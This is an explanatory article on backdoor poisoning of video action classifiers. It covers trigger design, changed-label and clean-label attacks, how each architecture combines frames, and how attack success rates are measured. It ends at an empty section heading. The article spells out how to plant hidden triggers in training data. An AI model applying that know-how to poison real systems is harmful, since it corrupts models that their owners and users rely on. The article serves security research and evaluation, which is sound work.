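# How model architecture affects the vulnerability of video action classifiers to backdoor attacks

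## Video action classifiers and backdoor poisoning

A video action classifier is a neural network that assigns a short video one label from a fixed list of actions, such as "Biking", "Playing Violin" or "Long Jump". Developers train it on thousands of human-labelled videos, often collected from the web or from third parties. An attacker who can tamper with the training videos can plant a backdoor, which is a learned link between a signal, called the trigger, and a class the attacker chooses. The model then outputs that class whenever a video contains the trigger. It behaves normally on other videos, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything.

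Classifiers differ mainly in how they combine frames over time. Some process every frame separately and merge the results late, while others mix neighbouring frames from the first layer on. A trigger in a video can also have a pattern across frames, so some designs may pick up a given trigger more readily than others. Researchers have tested this in a few experiments, the main ones from 2020 to 2024.

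### From video to label

A network rarely processes a whole video. The average video in UCF-101, a standard benchmark, lasts 7.21 seconds at 25 frames per second, or about 180 frames. The software selects a smaller set of frames, called a clip, and crops each one to a square. A common clip size is 32 frames of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. That is about 4.8 million numbers, compared with about 150,000 for a single image of the same size. The network computes one score per class for each clip. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

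How clips are sampled and cropped matters a good deal for backdoors. In *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition*, Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2018) drew one random clip from each video during training, rescaled it by a random amount, and cut out a random 224 × 224 square, sometimes mirrored. At test time they spaced ten clips evenly along the video, took three overlapping 256 × 256 squares from each, and averaged the softmax scores over all 30 views. In *TSM*, Lin, Gan and Han (2018) used a protocol that takes less computation when measuring efficiency, with a single clip and only the central square.

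Suppose an attacker adds a 20-pixel patch to the bottom right corner of a UCF-101 video after software has enlarged its frames from 320 × 240 to 341 × 256 pixels. A central 224-pixel square misses the patch. With three squares side by side, only the rightmost contains it, so the trigger is present in a third of the views being averaged. Sampling frames can also miss the trigger. If it is on one frame in the middle of a 180-frame video, a random run of 32 consecutive frames will include it about one time in five. Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) identified both risks in *Look, Listen, and Attack* as constraints that do not apply to image backdoors in this form.

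### The benchmark datasets

Nearly all the experiments use two rather old and small collections. One of them, *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012), contains 13,320 YouTube videos in 101 classes, from applying eye makeup to playing with a yo-yo. Each class consists of 25 groups of four to seven videos that share features such as a background or an actor, so the collection is less varied than 13,320 unrelated videos would be. The three usual divisions into training and test sets therefore keep all the videos from a group in the same set (*Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods*, 2016).

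HMDB-51 has about 7,000 videos in 51 classes, taken from films and the web. The original paper by Kuehne, Jhuang and colleagues (2011), *HMDB*, gives 6,766 videos, while the official page, Serre Lab's *HMDB51*, gives 6,849. Each of the three standard splits uses 70 videos per class for training and 30 for testing. Kuehne and colleagues wanted classes that differ more in movement than in pose. In a small check, they had people mark the positions of 14 body joints, then classified actions from the joints in single frames. Accuracy was over 98% on an earlier sports dataset but 35% on ten HMDB-51 classes, where motion features from the whole video reached 54%.

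Kinetics is far larger than UCF-101 and HMDB-51. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) describes 306,245 clips of about ten seconds in 400 classes, each from a different YouTube video. The 2020 edition, described in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020), has 700 classes with at least 700 clips each. Backdoor research mostly uses Kinetics as a starting point. Networks tend to overfit UCF-101 and HMDB-51 because these datasets are so small, so researchers commonly take weights already trained on Kinetics and continue training ("fine-tune") on the smaller dataset. The network in such an experiment already recognises actions well when training on poisoned videos begins.

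Classifiers need little temporal information to do well on any of the three datasets, which makes the datasets poorly suited to comparing ways of combining frames. Lin and colleagues took a network that processes each frame separately and averages the results, and added a component that mixes information from neighbouring frames. Accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points on Kinetics, 4.2 on UCF-101 and 8.8 on HMDB-51. It rose by 28 points on the first version of Something-Something, a dataset whose classes depend much more on the order of events. A classifier can evidently achieve most of its accuracy on UCF-101 from the appearance of single frames.

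### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants a UCF-101 classifier to classify any video that has a small chequered patch in the corner as "Apply Eye Makeup", the target class. The attacker adds the patch to some training videos from other classes, such as videos of a cyclist, a diver and a man playing the violin, and changes their labels to "Apply Eye Makeup". The rest of the training set is unchanged.

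In symbols, the patch replaces a video $x$ with

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\,x + m\,t,$$

where $t$ holds the pixel values of the patch and the mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The training set $D$ now consists of a clean part $D_c$ and a poisoned part $D_p$, and the poisoning rate is $|D_p|/|D|$, the share of training videos that the attacker has altered.

Training then runs as usual. The network adjusts its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over $D_c$ and $D_p$ together. This loss grows as the probability the network gives to the supplied label shrinks. The videos of the cyclist, the diver and the violinist have little in common except the patch and the label, so the easiest way for the network to predict that label for all of them is to associate the patch with it. This lowers the loss, just as associating bicycles with "Biking" does.

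In testing, the model should still classify a new cycling video without the patch as "Biking". Clean accuracy is the share of such unmodified test videos that it classifies correctly. When the patch is added to the same video, the model should classify it as "Apply Eye Makeup". The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of patched test videos from other classes that the model labels "Apply Eye Makeup".

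The cyclist example is a changed-label attack, which is easy to detect because anyone who watches the video and reads its label will see that the two don't match. A clean-label attack avoids this problem because the attacker alters only videos that already belong to the target class and leaves every label unchanged. A reviewer would see a correctly labelled video of a person applying makeup, perhaps with an odd patch in the corner.

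In a clean-label attack, the network learns a much weaker association between the trigger and the label. A makeup video with a patch still shows makeup, so the network can reach the label without using the patch. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020), Zhao, Ma and colleagues argued that convolutions may filter the trigger out as irrelevant. Attackers try to compensate by disturbing the video's ordinary content, so that it is less useful to the network, or by optimising the trigger.

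Attackers who leave labels unchanged also have far fewer videos to work with. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues altered 30 of the 101 training videos in the class "Apply Eye Makeup", which is 30% of the target class but only about 0.3% of the whole training set. Even altering every video in the class would poison only about 1% of UCF-101, or 2% of HMDB-51. Hammoud and colleagues, who changed labels, poisoned 10% of the whole set. A poisoning rate therefore means little unless it is clear whether it is a percentage of the target class or of the whole training set.

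### What the attacker controls

In the weaker scenario, the attacker only supplies data and somebody else trains the network. Zhao and colleagues assumed this scenario. Their attacker can add a small number of altered videos to the training set, has access to the training data and knows which architecture the victim will use, but knows nothing else about how the victim trains. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, objected that access to the clean training set is an impractical assumption. Their attacker inserts mislabelled videos and does not know the architecture.

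Hammoud and colleagues gave the attacker much more. In their scenario the victim hands over the data and the choice of network, the attacker does the training, and the victim accepts the finished model if it performs well on a private validation set. (They write that Zhao and colleagues had used this same scenario. The 2020 paper describes end users who train the network themselves, so that seems to be a misreading.)

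This difference affects any comparison between architectures. An attacker who trains the model knows the clip length and the size of the cropped squares, and can add the trigger after sampling and cropping. In their main experiments, Hammoud and colleagues added the trigger to every frame of the sampled clips, in both training and evaluation. Li and colleagues embedded theirs in videos they had already reduced to 32 frames. In both cases, the trigger was sure to be among the frames that reached the network. Such tests can show whether an architecture learns a trigger, but they are much less informative about whether the trigger would have reached the network if the attacker had uploaded a full-length video and had no control over the sampling.

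An attacker who knows a network's architecture can optimise a trigger against that network. The success rate then depends on how well the trigger fits the network as well as on how susceptible the network is. A fixed trigger, designed without reference to any network, makes it easier to compare how susceptible different architectures are.

### Five triggers from image research

Most of the fixed triggers in the video experiments come from work on still images, and the same five recur. BadNet stamps a small patch onto the picture. Blend mixes in a second image, usually too faintly for a person to notice. SIG adds a sine wave to the pixel values, which produces regular stripes. WaNet warps the picture, shifting its content slightly without adding anything. FTrojan changes a middle and a high frequency in the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, so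 the change spreads thinly over many pixels.

An attacker can apply an image backdoor trigger to video by adding it identically to every frame or by varying it between frames. Hammoud and colleagues did both. In their varying versions, each frame gets a new patch position for BadNet, new random noise for Blend, a different frequency for SIG, a new warping for WaNet and a different frequency component for FTrojan. Both approaches are frame-wise because the attacker adds a complete trigger to each frame separately. Li and colleagues instead spread a trigger over the whole clip, so that no single frame contains all of it.

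The image triggers are still in use. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (December 2025) used BadNet, Blend and WaNet as baselines, though for models that outline objects in video rather than classify actions.

### The disagreement of 2020 and 2023

Zhao and colleagues presented their paper as the first on video backdoors. That is true at most of action recognition, because Bhalerao, Barni and colleagues (2019), in *Luminance-based Video Backdoor Attack Against Anti-spoofing Rebroadcast Detection*, had already attacked a system meant to detect rebroadcast video. But it was Zhao and colleagues who made the claim that later work had to answer: existing image backdoors are "far less effective on videos". They listed four conditions under which such attacks are likely to fail:

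- the input has more dimensions, as a video has compared with an image;
- the resolution is high;
- the dataset has many classes with few examples in each;
- the attacker may not change labels.

An attack on UCF-101 with clean labels meets all four at once.

Three years later, Hammoud and colleagues attributed this pessimism to a narrow test, since Zhao and colleagues had tried only visible patches with clean labels. They argued that image backdoors carry over to video very well when the attacker changes labels and uses a wider range of triggers. The workshop version, *Look Listen and Attack* (2024), takes the same position.

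The two claims are more compatible than the tone of the exchange suggests. Only one group changed labels, and one group poisoned a share of the whole training set about thirty times as large as the other's. Either difference alone could explain why one attack failed and the other succeeded.

The dispute has little to do with architecture. None of the four conditions concerns network design, and both groups worked mostly with the same network, I3D, whose convolutions cover several consecutive frames at once. Testing whether the way a network combines frames makes a difference requires running the same attack on different networks. Zhao and colleagues also attacked a frame-by-frame network with a recurrent layer on top, Hammoud and colleagues tested two designs besides I3D, and Li and colleagues ran their attack on four networks with 3D convolutions and on a transformer.

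## How each design combines frames, and which triggers it can register

A network can learn a backdoor only if the trigger changes something the network computes. If a flicker leaves every feature unchanged, no amount of poisoned training data will connect it to the target class. A layer that processes one frame at a time cannot respond to a change between frames, so the triggers a network can learn depend largely on which layer first combines values from different frames.

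### Merging frames at the end

The simplest design runs an image classifier on each frame and averages the scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal Segment Networks*, divided a video into $K$ segments of equal length and drew one short snippet at random from each. When the snippets are single frames $x_1,\dots,x_K$, the network (TSN for short) computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_k)\right),$$

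where $f(x_k)$ is the list of class scores for frame $k$ and the weights of $f$ are the same for every frame. They trained with three segments and tested with 25 frames.

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so shuffling the frames does not change the prediction. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2017) tested this on real videos in *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning*. They replaced every 3D filter in I3D with a 2D one, trained the network on videos in normal order and tested it on reversed ones. Accuracy on Something-Something was 34.4% forwards and 35.2% backwards. The small gap probably comes from two pooling layers that still merged adjacent frames. With its 3D filters, I3D's accuracy fell from 45.8% forwards to 15.2% backwards.

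On Kinetics, though, the unmodified I3D scored 71.1% whether the videos played forwards or backwards. The architecture can learn to tell the two apart, but doing so helps little with the Kinetics classes. Many backdoor experiments start from Kinetics weights, so a design may be able to register a temporal pattern that its pretrained weights don't detect. The poisoned training then has to develop the necessary filters.

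A recurrent layer adds memory to the frame-by-frame approach. Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description*, turned each frame into a vector with a 2D network, then fed the vectors one at a time to a long short-term memory layer (LSTM). At frame $t$ the LSTM updates a memory $c_t$ and an output $h_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

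The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication, and $g_t$ is the new content. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ hold values between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep, how much new content to add and how much to output, respectively. The LSTM computes the gates and the new content from the current frame's vector $v_t$ and the previous output $h_{t-1}$. For example, the forget gate is $f_t = \sigma(W_{xf}v_t + W_{hf}h_{t-1} + b_f)$, where $\sigma$ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1. Since $h_{t-1}$ depends on earlier frames, an LSTM can respond to the order of frames and to changes between them.

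However, the LSTM can only use what the 2D network passes to it. In *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, Carreira and Zisserman (2017) placed an LSTM with 512 units after the last average-pooling layer, which averages features across all positions in the frame. They cautioned that such a network may miss fine, low-level motion. For instance, a small patch that jumps between two corners could produce nearly the same pooled vector in both places, so the LSTM would have almost no difference to detect.

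The effect of a trigger in a single frame also depends on which outputs the classifier uses for its prediction. Donahue and colleagues averaged the class probabilities over all 16 frames of a clip, so a trigger in the first frame can influence all 16 outputs, while a trigger in the last frame can influence only the last. In testing, Carreira and Zisserman used only the output at the last frame, so a trigger in the first frame has to remain in memory until then to affect the prediction. If the forget gate is 0.9 at every step, about 21% of the original content remains after 15 steps.

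### Temporal shift as a sparse 3D convolution

The temporal shift module (TSM) also uses 2D convolutions, but it mixes information between frames inside the network. Before a convolution, it moves one eighth of the feature channels one frame forward and another eighth one frame back. In a layer with 256 channels, the convolution at frame $t$ therefore uses 192 channels from frame $t$, 32 from the frame before and 32 from the frame after.

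Lin and colleagues started from the observation that a convolution consists of a shift followed by multiplication and addition. Their argument extends to several channels as follows. Let $X_{c,t}$ be the feature map of channel $c$ at frame $t$, and let $*$ stand for 2D convolution over the picture. An ordinary 2D layer computes output channel $d$ as

$$Y_{d,t} = \sum_c W_{d,c} * X_{c,t}.$$

After the shift, channel $c$ comes from frame $t+s_c$, where the offset $s_c$ is $-1$, $0$ or $+1$ depending on the channel. The layer now computes

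$$Y_{d,t} = \sum_c W_{d,c} * X_{c,t+s_c} = \sum_c \sum_{\tau=-1}^{1} K_{d,c,\tau} * X_{c,t+\tau},$$

with

$$K_{d,c,\tau} = \begin{cases} W_{d,c} & \text{if } \tau = s_c,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The double sum is a 3D convolution that spans three frames. For each input channel, two of the kernel's three time slices are fixed at zero, so each channel contributes from only one time offset. In ResNet-50, the image network that Lin and colleagues mostly used, the convolution right after the shift covers a single pixel, so the equivalent 3D kernel spans three frames and one pixel.

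The zeros do restrict the layer. A full 3D kernel can subtract a channel's previous value from its current value directly. A shifted layer has only one of those values for each channel, so it must get the other from a second channel that carries similar information at a different offset, or use the skip connection. Lin and colleagues put the shift inside the residual branch, whose output the network adds to the block's unshifted input. If the branch learns to output the negative of the previous frame's value, the sum is a frame difference. Neither method seems hard to learn.

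Lin and colleagues also measured how the restriction affects ordinary accuracy. They replaced every shift with a learned convolution three frames long and one pixel wide, which raised the number of parameters from 24.3 to 33.0 million. Accuracy on Something-Something was 44.9% with the learned convolutions and 45.6% with the shifts. This is reasonable evidence that the sparse shifts capture most of what a short temporal kernel can, at least for recognising actions.

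Its reach grows with depth. Each shift adds one frame on either side, so after $B$ blocks a feature can depend on $1+2B$ frames. ResNet-50 has $3+4+6+3 = 16$ blocks, which gives 33 frames. Lin and colleagues used clips of 8 or 16 frames, so the last layers can combine information from the entire clip. With 8 frames, seven blocks are enough for the first frame to influence the last, and the network reaches that point before it is halfway through. (A variant for live video shifts features only from past to future, and its 16 blocks reach 16 frames back and none ahead.)

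Whether a model is 2D or 3D is therefore a poor guide to whether it uses time. Given the algebra above, it is unsurprising that a lagging-video trigger worked on TSM, although Hammoud and colleagues remarked that it did so "even though TSM is a 2D based model". Lin and colleagues, who introduced TSM, reported in the 2021 version of their paper that it learns spatiotemporal action concepts that plain 2D networks cannot model.

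The label can also hide differences in how networks combine frames. In *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition*, Tran, Wang and colleagues (2017) distinguished two networks built from 2D convolutions. One processes each frame separately and pools the results at the end. The other stacks all $L$ frames into a single image with $3L$ colour channels. The first layer of the stacked version has a separate weight for every frame, so it can subtract one frame from another, but it also merges the frames, so later layers cannot compare them. Wang and colleagues experimented with a more direct approach, adding the differences between consecutive frames as an extra input so that an ordinary image network does not have to compute the change over time itself.

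### Full 3D convolution

A 3D convolution slides a block of weights over height, width and time:

$$Y_{d,t,y,x} = \sum_c \sum_{\tau,i,j} K_{d,c,\tau,i,j}\, X_{c,\,t+\tau,\,y+i,\,x+j}.$$

Every input channel has its own weight at every time offset, so a single filter can respond to a brightness change, a moving edge or a patch that appears in one frame and vanishes in the next. In the version of I3D that Carreira and Zisserman built on the Inception image network, the first convolution already spans seven frames of raw pixels. Deeper in the network a feature can depend on 23 frames, then 59, and finally 99. (The I3D that Hammoud and colleagues attacked used ResNet-50 instead, so these exact figures don't carry over.)

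I3D's weights come from an image classifier. Carreira and Zisserman "inflated" each $N \times N$ filter to $N \times N \times N$ by copying its weights $N$ times along the time axis and dividing them by $N$. They wanted the network to respond to a still picture repeated as a video in exactly the way the image classifier had responded to the picture. If $w$ is the original filter, the inflated one computes

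$$\sum_{\tau} \frac{w}{N} * X_{t+\tau} = w * \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\tau} X_{t+\tau}\right),$$

which amounts to applying the old filter to the average of $N$ frames. An inflated network thus begins as a temporal smoother. It is three-dimensional in form, but to begin with its filters dampen rapid flicker instead of detecting it.

Training on Kinetics only partly changes this. Xie and colleagues found that, in the lowest layers of a trained I3D, the weights for neighbouring frames clustered close to zero, so these layers had more or less become 2D filters. In the higher layers, the weights spread out across the time offsets. An I3D pretrained on Kinetics therefore does much of its early processing frame by frame and combines frames mainly in later layers, where the features describe objects and body parts. A trigger made of faint frame-to-frame changes in pixel values would have to pass through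 the early layers, or poisoned training would have to alter them.

Researchers disagreed about where 3D convolutions help most. Xie and colleagues found that using them only in the upper layers gave better accuracy for the same amount of computation than using them only in the lower layers. Tran and colleagues argued that networks should model motion in their low to middle layers, and found that networks with 3D convolutions only in the early layers beat comparable 2D networks by about 3 to 4 percentage points. Xie and colleagues replied that the differences Tran's group had found between the two arrangements were small and confounded by differences in computation. The choice could matter more for backdoors than for accuracy, because a network with 3D convolutions only in its upper layers can lose a low-level temporal trigger before it combines any frames.

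### Splitting space from time

A factorised 3D convolution performs the spatial and temporal steps one after the other. Xie and colleagues' S3D network replaces a filter of size $k_t \times k \times k$ with a spatial filter of size $1 \times k \times k$ followed by a temporal filter of size $k_t \times 1 \times 1$. The split reduced I3D's parameters from 12.06 to 8.77 million and raised its accuracy on Kinetics from 71.1% to 72.2%.

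Tran and colleagues did the same in R(2+1)D, except that they kept the number of parameters constant. For a layer with $N_{i-1}$ input channels, $N_i$ output channels, and a kernel $t$ frames long and $d$ pixels wide, they put

$$M_i = \left\lfloor \frac{t d^2 N_{i-1} N_i}{d^2 N_{i-1} + t N_i} \right\rfloor$$

channels between the two steps. With 64 channels in and out and a $3 \times 3 \times 3$ kernel, $M_i$ is 144. The spatial step then has $64 \times 9 \times 144 = 82{,}944$ weights and the temporal step $144 \times 3 \times 64 = 27{,}648$, which together equal the 110,592 of the full 3D layer.

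They also placed a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, between the spatial and temporal steps. The spatial step can therefore detect a pattern within each frame, such as a bright patch, before the temporal step compares the detections across frames. Tran and colleagues found that this arrangement was easier to train than full 3D convolution, with lower error on both the training and test data. Whether it also makes a backdoor easier to learn is an open question, but a network with this split can still register temporal triggers. S3D has temporal filters in all four parallel branches of each Inception block, whereas I3D has three-dimensional filters in only two.

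### Two frame rates

SlowFast runs two 3D networks side by side on the same video. In the standard example from Feichtenhofer and colleagues, both sample the same 64-frame stretch. The Slow pathway takes 4 frames, one in every 16, and the Fast pathway takes 32, one in every 2. The Fast pathway has an eighth as many channels and uses about 20% of the total computation.

The Slow pathway has temporal filters only in the last two of its four groups of blocks, so its early layers process each frame separately. Feichtenhofer and colleagues found that adding temporal filters earlier reduced accuracy. When frames are 16 apart, a fast-moving object may have left the small area that an early filter covers. The Fast pathway has temporal filters in every block, starting with a first layer that spans five of its frames. Connections at four points carry its features to the Slow pathway, and the final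 classifier uses both pathways.

A trigger can therefore enter SlowFast through either pathway. A detailed pattern that stays the same in every frame suits the Slow pathway, which has far more channels for spatial detail. A rapid change is more likely to register in the Fast pathway. Averaging results over "3D networks" hides this difference, since the Slow pathway's early layers process each frame separately, as TSN's do.

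### Attention across space and time

*Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduces TimeSformer, a video model that uses no convolution. TimeSformer cuts each frame into squares of 16 × 16 pixels. A 224 × 224 frame gives 196 squares, so its standard eight-frame clip gives 1,568. The network turns each square into a vector and adds a learned code for the square's position in the frame and in time.

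For square $p$ in frame $t$, an attention layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It then compares the query with the keys of other squares and takes a weighted sum of their values:

$$\alpha_{(p,t),(p',t')} = \operatorname{softmax}_{(p',t')}\!\left(\frac{q_{(p,t)}^{\top} k_{(p',t')}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad s_{(p,t)} = \sum_{p',t'} \alpha_{(p,t),(p',t')}\, v_{(p',t')}.$$

$D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. (The full version also includes one extra vector that collects information for the final classification.)

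The choice of squares in the sum determines how the network handles time. Space-only attention uses only squares from the same frame. Joint attention uses the squares from every frame, which takes 1,569 comparisons per square. Divided attention, the version Bertasius and colleagues preferred, compares a square first with those at the same position in other frames and then with the others in its own frame, which takes only 206 comparisons per square.

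Space-only attention was nearly as accurate as divided attention on Kinetics (76.9% against 78.0%) but much less accurate on the second version of Something-Something (36.6% against 59.5%). Transformers vary as much as convolutional networks do in their use of time, so knowing that a model is a transformer is not enough to tell which triggers it can register.

Attention weights are positive and add up to one, so the sum above is a weighted average. To compute a difference between frames, the network has to subtract that average from the square's own vector, which it can do with a negative output weight and the skip connection around the layer. Time attention connects any two frames in the first block, so that block can already register a trigger that varies slowly over the whole clip. TSM needs several blocks to connect distant frames.

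### A flicker that leaves the average unchanged

Suppose the brightness of a point is 100 in each of four frames, and an attacker changes it to 103, 97, 103, 97. The average is still 100, so a network that applied the same linear function to each frame and averaged the results would produce the same output as before.

A filter that subtracts the previous frame from the current one gives 0, 0, 0 for the original and −6, +6, −6 for the altered version. These differences largely cancel if the network averages them directly. After a ReLU they become 0, 6, 0, with an average of 2. So even a temporal filter needs a nonlinear step before the final pooling to prevent this cancellation, and all the networks described here have many such steps. TSM, 3D convolutions, factorised convolutions and time attention can all compute the difference. An LSTM can too, if the 2D network beneath it passes the brightness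 on.

Real frame-by-frame networks also contain nonlinear steps, so they may still register the flicker. For example, a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-100)$ for each frame outputs 0 for every frame of the original video and 3, 0, 3, 0 for the altered one, so its average output rises from 0 to 1.5.

This works only because the threshold happens to match the video's brightness. In a video with a brightness of 120, the flicker gives 123, 117, 123, 117. The same unit then outputs 23, 17, 23, 17, which averages 20, the same as for the unaltered video. The difference filter still gives ±6, because subtracting one frame from the next cancels the brightness they share. A frame-by-frame network would have to detect a change of 3 among natural brightness differences many times larger.

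A flicker is much easier for a frame-averaging network to detect if it affects only a small patch. A spatial filter can subtract the surroundings from the patch, which gives +3 in one frame and −3 in the next, whatever the overall brightness. If two filters of opposite sign are each followed by a ReLU, both have a positive average output across frames. A flicker can go undetected by frame-averaging networks only if it is faint and nearly uniform across the picture. Triggers with any spatial texture leave something to detect in single frames, even when their full pattern exists only over time.

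### Sampling can hide a trigger from any design

Now return to the 180-frame video with a trigger on a single frame. If the software samples $n$ frames and each frame has the same chance of selection, the clip includes the altered one with probability $n/180$. That is about 4.4% for 8 frames and 17.8% for 32. (For a run of 32 consecutive frames, 17.8% is the average over all positions of the altered frame.)

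If TSM runs on 8 frames and I3D on 32, I3D has four times as many chances to receive the frame containing the trigger. This difference comes entirely from sampling and disappears if both networks use the same number of frames. Published default frame counts vary widely. Carreira and Zisserman trained I3D on 64 frames but tested it on whole videos, so their tests would always include the altered frame.

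Missed triggers also interfere with training. In a changed-label attack, whenever a clip omits the altered frame, the network trains on an ordinary cycling video with the wrong label. With a new sample of frames in each of ten passes through the data, the network would receive the trigger from a given poisoned video 0.44 times on average with 8 frames and 1.8 times with 32.

When a network averages frame scores, sampling more frames makes the attack harder because a single altered frame counts for less. If each of the other $n-1$ frames favours the true class over the target class by a margin $m$, the altered frame must favour the target class by more than $(n-1)m$ to change the result. This threshold is $7m$ with 8 frames and $31m$ with 32. Networks that mix frames earlier, or that keep the strongest response instead of the average, do not necessarily dilute a trigger in this way.

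The spacing between sampled frames also affects which triggers a model can register. The 103, 97, 103, 97 flicker repeats every two frames, so a sampler that takes every second frame receives only 103s or only 97s. SlowFast's Fast pathway would do this, and the flicker would reach it as a small, constant change in brightness. TimeSformer's standard setting of one frame in 32 has the same effect. Carreira and Zisserman's LSTM took one frame in five, which would preserve the alternation because five is odd. The spacing doesn't affect the trigger when the attacker adds it after sampling, as Hammoud and colleagues and Li and colleagues did.

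### Predictions

The predictions below are based on how the networks work, and experiments may contradict them. They cover only whether a network can register a trigger. How readily training connects the trigger to the target class also depends on the poisoning rate, the labels and the competing content in the videos.

A trigger that is plainly present in every frame, such as a fixed patch or regular stripes, should work on every design. All of them contain spatial filters that can detect it, and averaging across frames doesn't dilute it because every frame contains it. Architectures should therefore differ little in experiments with such triggers, particularly when the attacker changes labels and poisons a large share of the data.

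The designs should differ most on a trigger that consists only of the order of the frames. A network that averages separate frame scores cannot register this trigger, but TSM, 3D networks, LSTMs and attention across time can. They may need more poisoned examples to learn it if they were pretrained on Kinetics.

Networks that compare frames in their early layers should be best at registering faint, uniform flicker, and those that use frame averaging should be worst. An LSTM should fall in between, because it depends on what the 2D network passes on. Comparing frames early should help less with triggers that are spread over time but have spatial texture, since single frames still contain part of the pattern.

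TSM should behave much more like a 3D network than like TSN. If TSM and a 3D network differ, the number and spacing of sampled frames are worth checking before the zeros in TSM's equivalent kernel. When a trigger appears in only one or a few frames of a full-length video, frame sampling and how the network pools its scores should matter more than the type of convolution.

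## How vulnerability is measured and compared between architectures

To test predictions like these, nearly all researchers use the attack success rate (ASR) to measure how readily a network learns a backdoor. ASR is easy to compute, but networks with almost equal ASRs can differ a lot in how much poisoned training data they need to learn the backdoor, and a difference in ASR may come from the training procedure rather than the architecture.

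### Which videos count

Suppose the test set has $N$ videos $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$. Let $f(x)$ be the class the model outputs, $y^*$ the target class, and $\tilde{x}_i$ the video $x_i$ with the trigger added. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i)=y_i\}}{N}, \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i\neq y^*,\ f(\tilde{x}_i)=y^*\}}{\#\{i : y_i\neq y^*\}}.$$

The ASR excludes videos from the target class because a model should output $y^*$ for those with or without a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues and Hammoud and colleagues define it this way. It is unclear how Li and colleagues treated these videos. They measured accuracy and ASR on the "same" test set, but they counted triggered videos that the model "mis-classified" as the target class, which can't happen to a video that belongs to that class.

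The first of the three standard splits of UCF-101 has 9,537 training videos and 3,783 test videos, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. About 44 of the test videos belong to "Apply Eye Makeup", the first class alphabetically and the usual target. That leaves about 3,739 from other classes. If the 44 makeup videos count as successes, the reported figure becomes

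$$\frac{3739 \times \text{ASR} + 44}{3783},$$

which turns 97% into 97.03% and 0% into 1.2%. If they stayed in the denominator without counting as successes, no ASR could exceed 98.8%. Li and colleagues report values up to 99.9% on UCF-101, which rules this out. The remaining ambiguity hardly affects their high figures.

The figures from Hammoud and colleagues don't fit their own definition of ASR, which excludes videos from the target class. One of their UCF-101 results is 98.52%, which matches 56 failures in all 3,783 test videos. Without the target class there are 3,739 videos, and 55 failures would give 98.53% while 56 would give 98.50%. Similarly, their HMDB-51 result of 98.89% matches 17 failures in all 1,530 test videos (51 classes of 30), but no whole number of failures in the 1,500 outside the target class would produce it. They probably included the target class. This makes almost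 no difference near 100%, but it means that a network with no backdoor could score about 1% on UCF-101 and 2% on HMDB-51.

Studies also differ in whether their ASR covers videos that the network misclassifies even without a trigger. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks that alter videos only at test time, calculates ASR only over videos that the unattacked model classifies correctly. The three backdoor studies include the misclassified videos too.

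### Why a success rate near 100% hides differences

Hammoud and colleagues showed how much a high ASR can conceal by attacking I3D on UCF-101 with five image triggers. Their supplement gives the results when they altered only some of the 32 frames in each clip, using the same number in training and testing.

| Trigger (identical in each altered frame) | 1 frame | 8 frames | 16 frames | All 32 frames |
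|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 92.62% | 99.58% | 99.68% | 99.63% |
| Blend | 65.15% | 96.25% | 98.57% | 99.26% |
| SIG | 95.27% | 99.58% | 99.95% | 99.97% |
| WaNet | 69.84% | 94.90% | 98.36% | 99.84% |
| FTrojan | 3.52% | 3.75% | 95.00% | 99.34% |

With all 32 frames altered, the five ASRs are within 0.71 percentage points of each other, and WaNet is slightly ahead of BadNet. With one frame altered, WaNet is 23 points behind BadNet, and FTrojan barely works. These differences are between triggers on a single architecture, but the number of altered frames can also distort a comparison between architectures.

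To see how, imagine two networks whose ASR depends on the poisoning rate $r$ as

$$\text{ASR}(r) = \frac{1}{1 + (r_{50}/r)^2},$$

where $r_{50}$ is the rate at which half the triggered videos succeed. (The formula is invented for illustration.) Network A has $r_{50} = 0.5\%$ of the whole training set and network B has $r_{50} = 1\%$, so an attacker always needs twice as many poisoned videos for B. At a poisoning rate of 10%, A's ASR is 99.8% and B's is 99.0%, which most readers would call a tie. At 1%, the figures are 80% and 50%.

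Li and colleagues encountered this ceiling when they tested how the size of their trigger affects the ASR. Size made little difference at a poisoning rate of 20% of the whole set, so they reduced the rate to 5%. The differences between their networks were also much clearer at low rates. The four 3D networks had ASRs between 96.9% and 99.4% at 20%, but at 1% only R(2+1)D still learned the backdoor well, with an ASR of about 80%.

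The range can be just as wide in related tasks. *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition* (2024) concerns models that classify actions from the positions of body joints. In a changed-label attack on one such model, raising the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% increased the ASR from 14.72% to 98.55%. An experiment run only at 5% or above would have missed nearly all of this increase.

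### Measures that separate networks better

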